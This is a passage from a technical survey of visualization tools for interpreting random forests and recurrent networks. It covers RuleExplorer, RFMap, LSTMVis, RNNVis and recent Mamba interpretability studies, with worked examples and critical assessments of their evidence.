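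RuleExplorer had the highest fidelity on every data set, but its lead over RuleMatrix was often small. The credit card test set has about 173 applicants, so the difference there is less than one applicant. The lead was large only on the obesity data, which has seven classes. On the boosted models, RuleExplorer led on five data sets and tied with RuleMatrix on the sixth.

RuleExplorer's rules also had the highest average anomaly score for 10 of the 12 models. This is weaker evidence, because only RuleExplorer chooses rules by that score. For the other two models, the method with the highest score reproduced 52% of one model's predictions and 57% of the other's.

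The table also shows how often a short description disagrees with the model. For the credit card forest, about 1% of the rules reproduce 95% of the predictions, but for the wine forest the 80 rules disagree with the forest on about one wine in eight. The disagreement does not depend only on the number of rules in the model. On the obesity data, 80 rules matched 94.7% of the predictions of a boosted model with 30,458 rules, compared with 85.6% for the smaller random forest.

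### Finding errors in credit and stock models

In one case study, a bank account manager and a data scientist used RuleExplorer to examine a forest of 200 trees for approving credit card applications. The data set had 690 applicants, and the data scientist had added synthetic cases to bring the test set to 500 cases. The forest classified 83.6% of the test set correctly.

The manager first noticed a common rule that was wrong unusually often. It covered applicants with no job, no income and past defaults who were labeled "approved", although most similar applicants were labeled "rejected". He changed their labels to "rejected", and accuracy rose to 86.2% after retraining.

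He then sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed people with low to medium incomes. It covered one applicant, who was 18 and supposedly had ten years of work experience, and the manager changed this label too. The second rule approved applicants with some debt, a low credit score and a driver's licence. Most of them also had no past defaults and a certain level of income, and 98% of all applicants with both were approved. The manager concluded that the rule's conditions were not the real reason for the approvals, so the data scientist generated more varied training examples. Among the rest of the top 20 rules, they found one more labelling error and 15 more misleading associations. Correcting all of these raised accuracy to 88.6%.

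The two improvements amount to 13 and 12 more correct predictions out of 500. Some of this gain may reflect agreement with the manager's own criteria, because he both corrected the training labels and helped label the synthetic test cases. The more direct evidence for the anomaly score is that 18 of the 20 highest-scoring rules had a problem that the two experts could explain. Li and colleagues don't give the same count for 20 randomly chosen rules, so it is unclear how much the score helped.

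The other case study used a boosted model with 81,000 rules to predict whether US stocks would rise, fall or remain stable over seven days. One rule predicted a rise under conditions that normally pointed to stability. It applied only to banks, which had done well during the training period. The trader removed the industry feature, added new indicators and dropped nine redundant ones, and accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.2%. He checked each change on the same test data, so the final accuracy may be slightly overstated. A simulated trading strategy using the model earned an excess return of 48.7% over three months, though this could be luck because it covers only one short period.

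### Mapping rules by the examples they cover

Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich (2021), in *Random Forest Similarity Maps*, present a system called RFMap that shows every rule of a forest as a point on a map. Each point is a small pie chart of the classes in the rule's leaf, and rules with higher coverage have larger charts. The map places rules near each other if they apply to the same examples. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of examples that two rules cover, their distance is

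$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one rule covers examples 1 to 4 and another covers 3 to 5, they share two of the five examples, so their distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The projection method UMAP turns these distances into positions, and a further step moves overlapping charts apart.

Two rules from the same tree always have a distance of 1, because every example follows only one path through a tree. Clusters on the map therefore mainly contain rules from different trees that cover similar examples, even if the rules' conditions are quite different. Unlike ExMatrix, the map does not show these conditions, but the user can select a group of rules and see the feature values of the examples they cover.

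A second map places examples close together if they often end up in the same leaf, the similarity measure that da Silva and colleagues used for crabs. Clicking on an example highlights its rules on the first map. In a scenario with a breast cancer forest of 10 trees and 184 rules, the user selects a malignant case that the forest classified as benign. The user can see that eight of its rules are in the large benign cluster. The other two correctly predict malignancy, but few training examples support them, with a coverage of only 0.6% and 5%.

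### Grouping whole trees

Sondag and colleagues instead group whole trees, which requires a measure of how different two trees are. They build it up from the intervals in the rules. For one feature, let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the intervals that two rules allow. Their distance is

$$d_f = 1 - \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{\max(|I_1|, |I_2|)},$$

where the bars denote length. The intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.7 overlap by 0.2, and the longer one has length 0.5, so their distance is 0.6. The distance $d_R$ between two rules is the average of $d_f$ over all features. To compare tree $T_1$ with tree $T_2$, the program finds the closest rule in $T_2$ for each rule in $T_1$ and averages the distances:

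$$d(T_1, T_2) = \frac{1}{|R(T_1)|} \sum_{r \in R(T_1)} \; \min_{r' \in R(T_2)} d_R(r, r').$$

$R(T)$ is the set of rules of tree $T$. The program only matches rules that predict the same class. If $T_2$ has no rule that predicts the same class as the rule being matched, the distance for that rule is 1.

This measure ignores the order of the tests. Suppose features A and C both range from 0 to 1. One tree tests A ≤ 0.5 and then C ≤ 0.5 on both branches, while another tests C first and then A. Both trees divide the square of possible inputs into the same four quarters. If each quarter has the same class in both trees, every rule in the first tree has an exact copy in the second. All the interval distances are then zero, and so is the distance between the trees. The trees would differ under a measure that compares them node by node, because their roots test different features.

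Trees with identical predictions can still have a distance above zero. Suppose one tree predicts c1 if A ≤ 0.5 and c2 otherwise. A second tree does the same but also splits the c2 side at C = 0.5, predicting c2 on both sides. The distance from the first tree to the second is 0.125, and from the second to the first it is about 0.167. The distance depends on which tree comes first because it is averaged over that tree's rules.

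To form the clusters, the program describes each tree by its distances to all the others and merges similar trees step by step. The user can adjust the number of clusters with a slider. Sondag and colleagues also tried measures based on predictions, split points and tree structure, but on their test data these either separated the clusters poorly or were sensitive to outliers.

Two plots summarize each cluster. The Feature Plot has one row for each level of the trees, starting with the root, and each row is divided among the features in proportion to how often the trees test them at that level. The Rule Plot starts from the tree closest to all the others in the cluster. Each of that tree's rules gets a column, and the program assigns every other rule in the cluster to the most similar column with the same prediction. Within a column, each feature has a vertical strip that is darker where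 more of the assigned rules allow the value. A bar chart at the bottom shows how often the rules were right or wrong on the test data.

Sondag and colleagues applied the system to a data set of glass samples with six classes and nine features. The forest was 84% accurate, but it misclassified 25% of the samples from one type of building glass as another type, building float glass. In the Rule Plot of one cluster, the rules that led to confusion between the two types looked much like those that led to correct classifications. This suggests the two types differ only slightly on the measured features.

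The clusters also differed in how they used barium. In two of them, every tree tested barium first, and many could classify some samples perfectly after a few tests. In another, the trees often tested magnesium or sodium first, and their rules were more complicated. The random draw of features at each node may partly explain this difference. If the forest draws three of the nine features, a common choice, barium is available at the root in only a third of the trees.

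### What the summaries leave out

A selection of rules omits most of the votes. The credit card forest has 200 trees, so every applicant follows 200 paths, but RuleExplorer's first screen shows only 80 rules. It therefore omits at least 120 of the votes on any applicant. Even if the visible rules lead to the right prediction, the user cannot tell whether the vote was nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

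The Rule Plot includes every rule in a cluster, but each strip only counts how many rules allow each value of one feature. Like iForest's feature summary, which does this for a single case, it doesn't show which conditions belong to the same rule. Larger clusters make the overview simpler but combine more trees that may disagree. The user can open a cluster's individual trees to check, which again means reading them one by one.

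None of these overviews shows the forest's vote for all inputs. ExMatrix and RFMap can show the vote for one input at a time. Sondag and colleagues built a system that can filter the rules to those that apply to one example, but they found it difficult to compare the results across clusters. To find where the forest is close to a tie, the user also has to look at the predicted probabilities.

Users can also train a smaller forest instead of summarizing a large one. In another scenario for RFMap, a user compares two forests that predict how people vote in US presidential elections. The first has 20 trees with up to seven levels of tests and 1,596 rules in total, and is 94.48% accurate. The second has 30 trees with only two levels and 120 rules in total, and is 94.3% accurate. The user prefers the second forest because its rules have higher coverage, which he takes as a sign that it will work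 better on new data. But trees with at most four leaves are bound to have rules with high coverage, and the scenario includes no further test on new voters. The clearer advantage is that all 120 rules fit in one matrix, so the user can read the whole forest.

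## How LSTMVis searches hidden states for recurring patterns

Unlike the features in a random forest's rules, the hidden units of a recurrent network have no names, so a user can only learn what a unit responds to by looking at the text where it is active. In LSTMVis, the user marks a passage, and the program finds the units that stay active throughout it. It then searches a large body of text for other passages where the same units are active. If most of those passages are noun phrases, for example, the user can hypothesize that the units track noun phrases.

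Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues described the first version of LSTMVis in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Strobelt and colleagues published a revised paper in a visualization journal in 2018.

### Selecting a set of units

The upper half of the screen is a line chart with the words of the text along the horizontal axis. Each line represents one hidden unit, and its height at a word is the unit's value after the network reads that word. An early prototype used a heatmap, but Strobelt and colleagues dropped it because colour is a poor way to show exact values and because a heatmap draws attention to neighbouring rows, although the order of the units is arbitrary.

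With hundreds of units the lines overlap too much to follow, so the user filters them. The user drags across a range of words, from step $a$ to step $b$, and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" if its value is at or above the threshold at every step of the range. The selected set is therefore

$$S_1 = \Big\{\, c : \min_{a \le t \le b} h_{t,c} \ge \ell \,\Big\},$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at step $t$, and the minimum is the unit's lowest value in the range. The user can also require the units to be off just before the range, which adds the condition $h_{a-1,c} < \ell$, or just after it, which adds $h_{b+1,c} < \ell$. These options remove units that were already on before the phrase began or that stay on after it ends.

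The same procedure works on the cell state of an LSTM, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with.

### How the threshold changes the selection

One of the paper's illustrations uses the phrase "a little prince", with "of" before it and a full stop after it. Suppose a network has four units with these invented values:

| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
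| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the user selects "a little prince", the set depends on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Units on throughout the phrase | Units that are also off at "of" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
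| 0.75 | none | none |

A unit leaves the middle column once the threshold exceeds its lowest value in the phrase. Unit 4 reaches the highest values but leaves first because its value dips at "little".

The last column is less predictable. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 removes unit 3 but adds unit 2, whose value of 0.5 at "of" counts as on at the lower threshold and off at the higher one. When a unit appears or disappears, the user has to check whether the cause is its behaviour in the phrase or its value next to the phrase.

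LSTMVis also applies the same threshold to all units, although their values may vary over different ranges. A unit whose value stays between 0 and 0.25 never counts as on at a threshold of 0.3, even if its value changes regularly with the text. With a positive threshold, a value of −0.9 counts as off, just like zero. But a large negative value can affect the network's result as much as a large positive one, because the network multiplies each value by a weight.

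### Ranking the matches

For each candidate range elsewhere in the data, the program computes the set $S_2$ of units that are on throughout the range, using the same threshold and the same conditions on the neighbouring steps. It ranks the candidates by the number of units they share with the selection, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. Among candidates with equal overlap, it ranks those with fewer additional units, and so a smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, higher. It breaks any remaining ties by the length of the range.

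At a threshold of 0.3, the selected set in the example is {1, 2, 3}. The full phrase has an overlap of 3 and a union of 3 with this set. The word "prince" also has an overlap of 3, but unit 4 is on there too, so the union is 4 and the word ranks lower. Shortening a range can only add units to its set, so the second criterion never ranks part of a passage above the whole when both have the same overlap. The word "little" has the same set as the phrase, so the two are ranked by length.

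Because LSTMVis ranks passages by overlap first, additional units matter only in a tie. If the selection contains three units, a passage with those three and 100 others ranks above a passage with only two of the three. The ratio that RFMap uses to compare rules would reverse this order, since the first passage shares 3 of 103 units and the second shares 2 of 3. A low threshold makes this problem worse because more units are on everywhere. A very high threshold may leave only one unit in the selection. Every passage where that unit is on then has the same overlap, and the tie-breaks determine the whole ranking.

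A text of a million words contains about 500 billion ranges, so the program searches only those where a minimum number of the selected units are on. It displays the 50 best matches in the lower half of the screen and colours each word by how many selected units are on at that word. A histogram shows the lengths of the matches, and clicking on a bar keeps only matches of that length. If the user has supplied annotations, such as parts of speech, a second set of coloured cells shows the label of each word.

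### Nested parentheses, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tested the system on an artificial language made up of parentheses and the digits 0 to 4. The parentheses nest up to four levels deep, and each digit gives the depth at its position. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol and displayed its cell states, which changed mostly at parentheses. When they selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, several units were on, and the same pattern appeared at other fourth-level positions nearby, including an empty pair of parentheses and a run of three 4s.

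This is the easiest case to interpret, partly because a network cannot predict the digits well without tracking the depth. Its state must therefore contain that information, and the display only has to show where.

The second case used a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on real *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank, a collection annotated with grammatical structure. The model learned only to predict the next word, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned to distinguish types of phrases. They selected "a very marked improvement" and required the units to turn off when the network reached "improvement". All the matches shown are noun phrases, and they begin with different words. Selecting "has invited", with no condition on what follows, returned various verb phrases. In further trials, selecting noun phrases again returned almost entirely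 noun phrases, and selecting the beginnings of verb phrases returned mainly verb phrases.

The researchers then checked this on more data outside the tool. They computed the selected set for every multi-word phrase in the annotated part of the treebank and projected the sets with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions of the plot. The result covers far more phrases than the 50 matches on the screen, and nobody chose the examples by hand. But it does not prove that the units track phrases as such, because noun phrases consist mostly of articles, adjectives and nouns, and units that respond to these kinds of words would produce the same separation. A stricter test would compare the same word in different roles, such as "increase" in "a sharp increase" and "will increase".

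In the third case, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next chord in a collection of rock and pop songs containing 219,000 chords. They found single units that turned on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved. They show one such unit for each of three progressions, including I–V–vi–IV, in which each numeral stands for a chord built on that note of the scale. The same unit stayed on through variants of different lengths.

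Single units were rarely this informative in text, except for quotation marks, brackets and commas. The researchers attribute the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the chord data. The three progressions are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often the units were also on during other chords. A later version of the paper adds a use case on biomedical and genomic data.

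### What a match can establish

A good set of matches shows that certain units tend to be active together in passages with a certain property. This evidence is stronger when the property is rarer. If half of all phrases were noun phrases, 50 random phrases would include about 25 of them, so 50 out of 50 would be far above chance. But the same units might be off in most other noun phrases, which don't appear among the top matches. To find out, the user would have to count how many of all the annotated noun phrases have the pattern.

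Another difficulty is that a user can get many different sets of hidden states from one phrase by changing the threshold, the ends of the range and the conditions on either side. A user who keeps adjusting these settings until the matches look alike may find a pattern that holds only for those matches. Choosing the settings on one part of the text and then counting matches in another part would guard against this.

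Strobelt and colleagues state that LSTMVis cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis and is meant to provide clues for further analysis. A match does not show that the network uses the matched units. For example, a unit could respond to every article and stay on until the next noun, but have almost no effect on the predicted word because its outgoing weights are close to zero. Its line in the chart would look the same as that of a unit the network does use. Testing whether the network uses a unit requires an intervention, such as disabling the unit and measuring the change in the output.

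Failing to find a pattern is also weak evidence, because information can be spread over several units. Suppose a network distinguishes nouns from verbs by the difference between two units:

| Word | First unit | Second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Noun B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Noun C | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Verb A | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Verb B | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
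| Verb C | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

No threshold on either unit separates the nouns from the verbs. At 0.6, both units are on for noun A and verb A and off for all the other words, so a search that starts from noun A returns verb A. However, the difference between the two units' values separates the groups perfectly. The network can easily use this difference because its gates and output layer are based on weighted sums of the units.

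*Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks with physics-informed graph neural networks* (2026) describes an LSTM with 64 hidden units that models how a material responds to strain. Two weighted combinations of the units account for about 88% of the variance in its hidden states. When projected onto these two directions, the states form four clear clusters, which correspond to changes in the direction of the strain. Individual units may also reflect these clusters, but a user would have to piece them together from 64 separate lines.

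### The data LSTMVis needs

The program's GitHub page lists three required files: the state vectors for every time step, the ID number of the word at every time step, and a dictionary that maps the ID numbers to words. A short configuration file specifies which layers and states to display. Optional annotations go in separate files. They have to line up with the time steps, so if the model reads word fragments, someone has to convert whole-word labels into fragment labels.

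None of these files contains the model's weights. The user only has to export recorded values, so LSTMVis is easy to use with a network from any software. Without the weights, however, it cannot recompute a prediction after changing a unit, so any test of whether the network uses a pattern must be done outside LSTMVis.

### State-space models and other newer recurrent networks

Interest in recurrent language models revived with state-space models such as Mamba. These models update their state by

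$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where the network computes the coefficients $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each component of the state is multiplied by its own coefficient. As *On Memory* (2025) points out, each component then depends only on its own history. A component's line in a chart would in this respect be easier to follow than an LSTM unit's, which depends on gates that draw on all the other units.

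LSTMVis needs only a vector for every time step, so it could in principle display these states, but no one seems to have published an example. One obstacle is their size. *Naju* (2026) counts 16,384 state values per layer in the versions of Mamba-2 and xLSTM that it compares, about 25 times as many as in a layer of the *Wall Street Journal* model. At four bytes per value, recording one Mamba-2 or xLSTM layer of this size for a million words would take about 66 gigabytes, and the chart would need 16,384 lines.

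A more basic obstacle is that single components may mean little. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines models trained to remember pairs of items and return the second when given the first. The raw hidden state showed no clear pattern, but when it was projected into the model's vocabulary, the stored pairs appeared in a table close to the ideal one. The information was in combinations of components, which a threshold on each component would miss.

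Whether displaying individual parts of a model's memory is informative depends on the model's design. *Raven* (2026) presents a recurrent network that sends each token, a word or word fragment, to a limited number of memory slots. Drawings of its memory show one part of the network storing a password in separate slots, while ordinary tokens share other slots. Displaying individual slots is informative for this network because it keeps some items apart.

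In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) interpret combinations of state components in Mamba instead. They calculated how small changes in the state affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts, and used the result to rank words for any state. One prompt asked about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle is, without naming Seattle. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. This resembles a unit that stays on through a phrase in LSTMVis, except that the pattern involves the layer's whole state and the method associates it with a word.

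The method can also miss information. To answer another question, Mamba-2 had to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May. It gave the correct month number, but "May" never entered the top 100 words in the readout of its recurrent state. Late in the prompt, the word did appear in the residual stream, the vector that passes from one layer to the next at each token.

Wang and Reid also tested whether changing the concepts they could read in Mamba-2 would change its answers. On 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, they edited both the recurrent state and the residual stream to replace one concept with another, such as Brazil with Mexico. The model gave the answer that fitted the new concept (Spanish, in this example) only 7 times. This low number is limited evidence, because the model answered only 25 of the questions correctly without any edit, and a different kind of edit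 might have worked better. Still, the result illustrates that researchers can read a concept in a state without being able to control how the model uses it.

The methods most similar to LSTMVis's matching step use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal values from a small number of learned patterns, called features. Researchers then look up the passages where a feature is active. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained one on the memory of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that stores its memory as a matrix and adds a small update for each token. One feature was active at punctuation next to the numerals of a list, and another on fragments of newly introduced names.

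Young went beyond matching by replacing the model's own memory update with the feature active at that point. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's prediction closer to the original than deleting the update did, so the features capture something that affects the output. But which features appear depends on the random start of training. When he retrained the autoencoder, fewer than 1% of the individual features reappeared, so a feature labeled in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

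Reading the matching passages can also reveal that a pattern has no single meaning. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a Mamba feature that was active on a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. A user who saw only the slash would have mislabeled the feature. The study examined Mamba's residual stream, not its recurrent state.

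The same study compared features of Mamba with those of Pythia, a language model that uses attention instead of recurrence. A feature counted as on when its value was above zero. The researchers matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest overlap score, which is the number of tokens where both were on divided by the number where either was on. They classed 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned because their scores exceeded 0.35. But the highest score was only 0.41, so even the best pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens where either was on. Two unrelated features that were each on for half of all tokens would score about 0.33 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a comparison with random pairs to future work. Without one, the threshold of 0.35 gives little support to their conclusion that the two models learn nearly the same concepts.

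Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) also used annotations in a new way in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. They trained a second Mamba network to reconstruct a text from the original model's state at the end of that text, then used part-of-speech labels to see which kinds of words were missing. In passages of 256 tokens, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of the numbers for a model with 130 million parameters and 22.7% for one with 1.4 billion. Numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech for both models. Because the second network uses the whole state, this approach can find information that no single component reveals. However, an omitted number may still be in the state if the second network has not learned to extract it.

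## What hidden units respond to and how hidden states move

LSTMVis can only search for a pattern after the user has chosen a phrase. RNNVis, published a year later, calculates how much each word in the vocabulary changes each hidden unit on average, so the user begins with an overview of a whole layer. A system from 2021 tracks how the entire hidden state changes as the network reads a text.

### The expected response to a word

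Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe RNNVis, which works with the change in the hidden state at each word, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. If the hidden state starts at zero, these changes add up to the final state. A classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the units in that state, so it divides into one contribution per word:

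$$u \cdot h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot \Delta h_t,$$

where $u$ holds the output weights for the class and $T$ is the length of the text.

The change at a word also depends on the state before it, so the same word has different effects in different places. RNNVis averages over all of them. If word $w$ occurs $N_w$ times in the data, the expected response to it is

$$\hat s(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} \Delta h_t.$$

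This is a vector with one number per unit. For an LSTM, the program uses changes in the cell state instead of the hidden state.

Here is the calculation for one unit and two words, with invented values:

| Word | Unit before | Unit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| "great" | −0.2 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| "great" | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| "though", after praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
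| "though", after a complaint | −0.4 | 0.1 | +0.5 |

The unit's expected response to "great" is 0.4, and its expected response to "though" is 0. RNNVis explains a unit by listing the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative, so this unit's list could include "great" but not "though".

### What the average hides

The average of zero is misleading, because "though" moved the unit by 0.5 both times, in opposite directions, and each time reset it to 0.1. A word that never moves the unit would have the same average.

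RNNVis shows this variation in a separate view. When the user selects a word, the program draws two bands for each unit. The dark band covers the middle half of the unit's changes at that word, and the lighter band covers the 9th to the 91st percentile. The bands would be wide around zero for "though" and narrow for a word with no effect. They do not show which contexts raise or lower the unit. The user also has to know which word to select, because the lists and clusters use only averages.

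Averages can also credit a word with an effect that it doesn't have. For an LSTM, the update equation gives

$$\Delta c_t = i_t \odot g_t - (1 - f_t) \odot c_{t-1}.$$

The first term is new content, and the second is old content that the network forgets at this step. Suppose a cell rises to 0.8 at every "the" and returns to zero at the next word, whatever that word is. Many nouns directly follow "the", so they would have strongly negative expected responses, even though the cell reacts only to "the".

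### Clusters of units and words

A model with 600 units and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has six million expected responses. RNNVis treats them as a graph with words on one side and units on the other, where the weight of the edge between each word and unit is the expected response. The spectral co-clustering algorithm then groups words and units at the same time, pairing each group of units with a group of words.

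The program draws each unit as a small square and packs the squares of a group into a rectangle, which Ming and colleagues call a memory chip. It draws each group of words as a word cloud, with the most typical words in the largest type. When the user clicks a word, each square turns orange if the unit's expected response is positive and blue if it is negative. The display fits about 20 groups and 2,000 units, far more than a line chart can show legibly.

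Lines connect the chips to the word clouds. The width of a line depends on the average response between a group of words $W$ and a group of units $H$:

$$e(W, H) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|H|} \sum_{w \in W} \sum_{j \in H} \hat s(w)_j.$$

Positive and negative responses can cancel out here too. In one model that Ming and colleagues examined, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If a chip contained equal numbers of both types of unit, its line to these verbs would almost disappear. Clicking "buy" would reveal the cancellation, because the chip would then show both orange and blue squares.

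### Comparing language models

Ming and colleagues trained five two-layer language models on the Penn Treebank. One was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state. They measured performance by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that predicting the next word is about as uncertain as picking from 100 equally likely words.

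| Model | Units per layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 200 | 115.7 |
| Medium LSTM | 600 | 93.5 |
| Large LSTM | 1,500 | 88.0 |
| Simple recurrent network | 600 | 119.9 |
| GRU | 600 | 116.4 |

In the small LSTM, one word cloud contained prepositions such as "with" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "should". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and possessive pronouns, all of which often come before nouns. Like the phrase experiment with LSTMVis, these groupings suggest that a network trained only to predict the next word learns to distinguish grammatical classes. The averages use every occurrence of a word in the test data, so they do not depend on a user's choice of examples, but the average for a rare word may rest on only two or three occurrences.

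A model trained on Shakespeare gave a similar result. RNNVis placed "hath", "dost" and "art" in the same cloud as "have", "do" and "are". Most pairs of old and modern words had similar response distributions, but "thou" and "you" did not. An expert in classical literature told the researchers that the two words were used differently in Shakespeare's time, when "thou" was singular and informal.

The comparison between types of network is less convincing. As the networks read a sentence about a share offer, the simple network's units changed much more at each word than the medium LSTM's. Ming and colleagues suggest that updating less may help the LSTM remember. But they compared the simple network's hidden state with the LSTM's cell state, and these can have different scales. They also found that the range of the GRU's responses was closer to the LSTM's, and proposed that this explains why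 GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. In their own results, the two do not perform similarly. The GRU's perplexity is within four points of the simple network's and 23 points worse than that of the LSTM with the same number of units.

### Context and missing words in a sentiment model

In another case study, Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with 50 units to classify 20,000 Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They asked for two clusters and got one word cloud with "never" and "not" and another with "love", "awesome" and "helpful".

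They then compared two sentences built from the same two clauses, one praising the food and one complaining about unhelpful staff. The first sentence puts the praise before "though" and the complaint after it, and the second reverses the order. RNNVis displays a sentence as a row of small bar charts, one per word. Each chart has a bar for every group of units, with the group's positive values above a line and its negative values below it, and coloured tips show how much the word changed them. At "though", one group moved much further towards negative sentiment in the first sentence than in the second. Ming and colleagues conclude that the GRU had learned to treat the same word differently in different contexts. A simpler explanation might also be that "though" just pulls the state back towards neutral, which would move it further in the first sentence because the state was more positive before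 that word.

The clusters also led the researchers to a flaw in the training data. Common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, so the researchers checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the model, the word clouds included "rude", "worst" and "bad", and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The paper does not specify whether the test set was also balanced. If it was, the two accuracies come from different mixes of reviews and are not directly comparable. Counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance.

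Context can be studied more directly by measuring how one word changes the response to the next. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, did this for a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. They took 100 strongly positive and 100 strongly negative words and calculated how much a preceding word changed each word's effect on the prediction. "The" made almost no difference. "Extremely" strengthened both positive and negative words. "Not" made positive words less positive and negative words less negative, so averaging over all contexts would combine the effect of "great" on its own with its effect after "not".

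How much word order matters depends on the task. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the test reviews, accuracy fell by only about 4%, to roughly the level of a model that ignores word order. A word's average effect therefore accounts for most of the network's performance on sentiment. It would account for much less in a task such as tracking nested parentheses, where order is essential.

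### Measurements instead of words

RNNVis averages over all occurrences of a word, so it needs inputs that recur. A network that forecasts air pollution receives measurements such as temperature and wind speed, and an exact combination of readings may never occur twice. Shen, Wu and colleagues adapted the idea in MultiRNNExplorer, which they describe in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (2020). Their networks forecast pollution in Hong Kong from hourly readings of pollutants and weather. The researchers divided the area around each target station into 40 sectors by distance and direction, so one feature might be the wind speed in a nearby sector to the northeast.

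For each feature, the program sorts the time steps into three groups: the lowest quarter of the feature's values, the middle half and the highest quarter. It then checks whether a unit's outputs in any group differ from its outputs overall. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$R(j, f) = \max_{g}\; \sup_{x}\, \big| F_{j,g}(x) - F_j(x) \big|.$$

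$F_j(x)$ is the share of all of unit $j$'s outputs that are at or below $x$, and $F_{j,g}(x)$ is the same share within group $g$ of feature $f$. The program treats statistically insignificant gaps as zero.

This measure can detect effects that cancel out in an average. Suppose a unit's output is −0.5 half of the time and +0.5 the other half when sulphur dioxide is in its highest quarter, and close to zero otherwise. The mean is zero in every group. But 50% of the outputs in the high group are below −0.25, compared with 12.5% of all outputs, so the response is 0.375. The measure has no sign, so the user has to look at the distributions themselves to learn whether a unit rises or falls with a feature.

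In the Hong Kong data, the outputs of unit 92 differed clearly between low and high levels of PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) but hardly at all with sulphur dioxide. Unit 93 showed the opposite pattern.

Correlated features make such results hard to interpret. PM2.5 and PM10, a coarser measure, rise and fall together, so a unit that depended only on PM10 would also appear to respond to PM2.5. Shen and colleagues considered changing the input values and recording the effect on the units, but rejected this method because it is slow and unsuitable for correlated features. Comparing groups of real data avoids unrealistic inputs, but it cannot separate the effects of features that vary together.

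The same problem affects the clusters. Shen and colleagues tried spectral co-clustering, but it scored poorly because it paired each group of features with exactly one group of units, so they clustered features and units separately. PM2.5 and PM10 features formed one group, while temperature and humidity each formed their own. Features that are correlated in the data tend to produce similar responses in almost any network, so these groups are weak evidence of what the model learned. Changes during training are more informative because the data stay the same. After 5 passes through the training data, sea-level pressure, station pressure and dew point shared a cluster, which split in two after the 40th pass.

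MultiRNNExplorer also displays the gradient of the forecast with respect to each input, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that input would affect the forecast. Early in training, the five most important features were all nearby particle levels, and only the latest hours mattered. Later, wind speed and sulphur dioxide were also among the most important features. The experts found this plausible, since wind carries pollution to Hong Kong from the mainland and sulphur dioxide can form particles.

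For one PM2.5 feature, a GRU's forecasts were also sensitive to the earliest hours of the input, while a simple recurrent network's were not. The GRU had a lower mean squared error (4.32 compared with 5.31). This fits the idea that the GRU uses the daily cycle, although the lower error could have other causes.

### Following a film review word by word

Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf (2021), in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states*, visualize whole hidden states rather than try to explain individual units. Their system records the hidden state after every word of every test text and uses t-SNE to draw each state as a point. It then calculates the output the model would give if the text ended at that word. They call this output the expected prediction, though it is not an average like the expected response in RNNVis.

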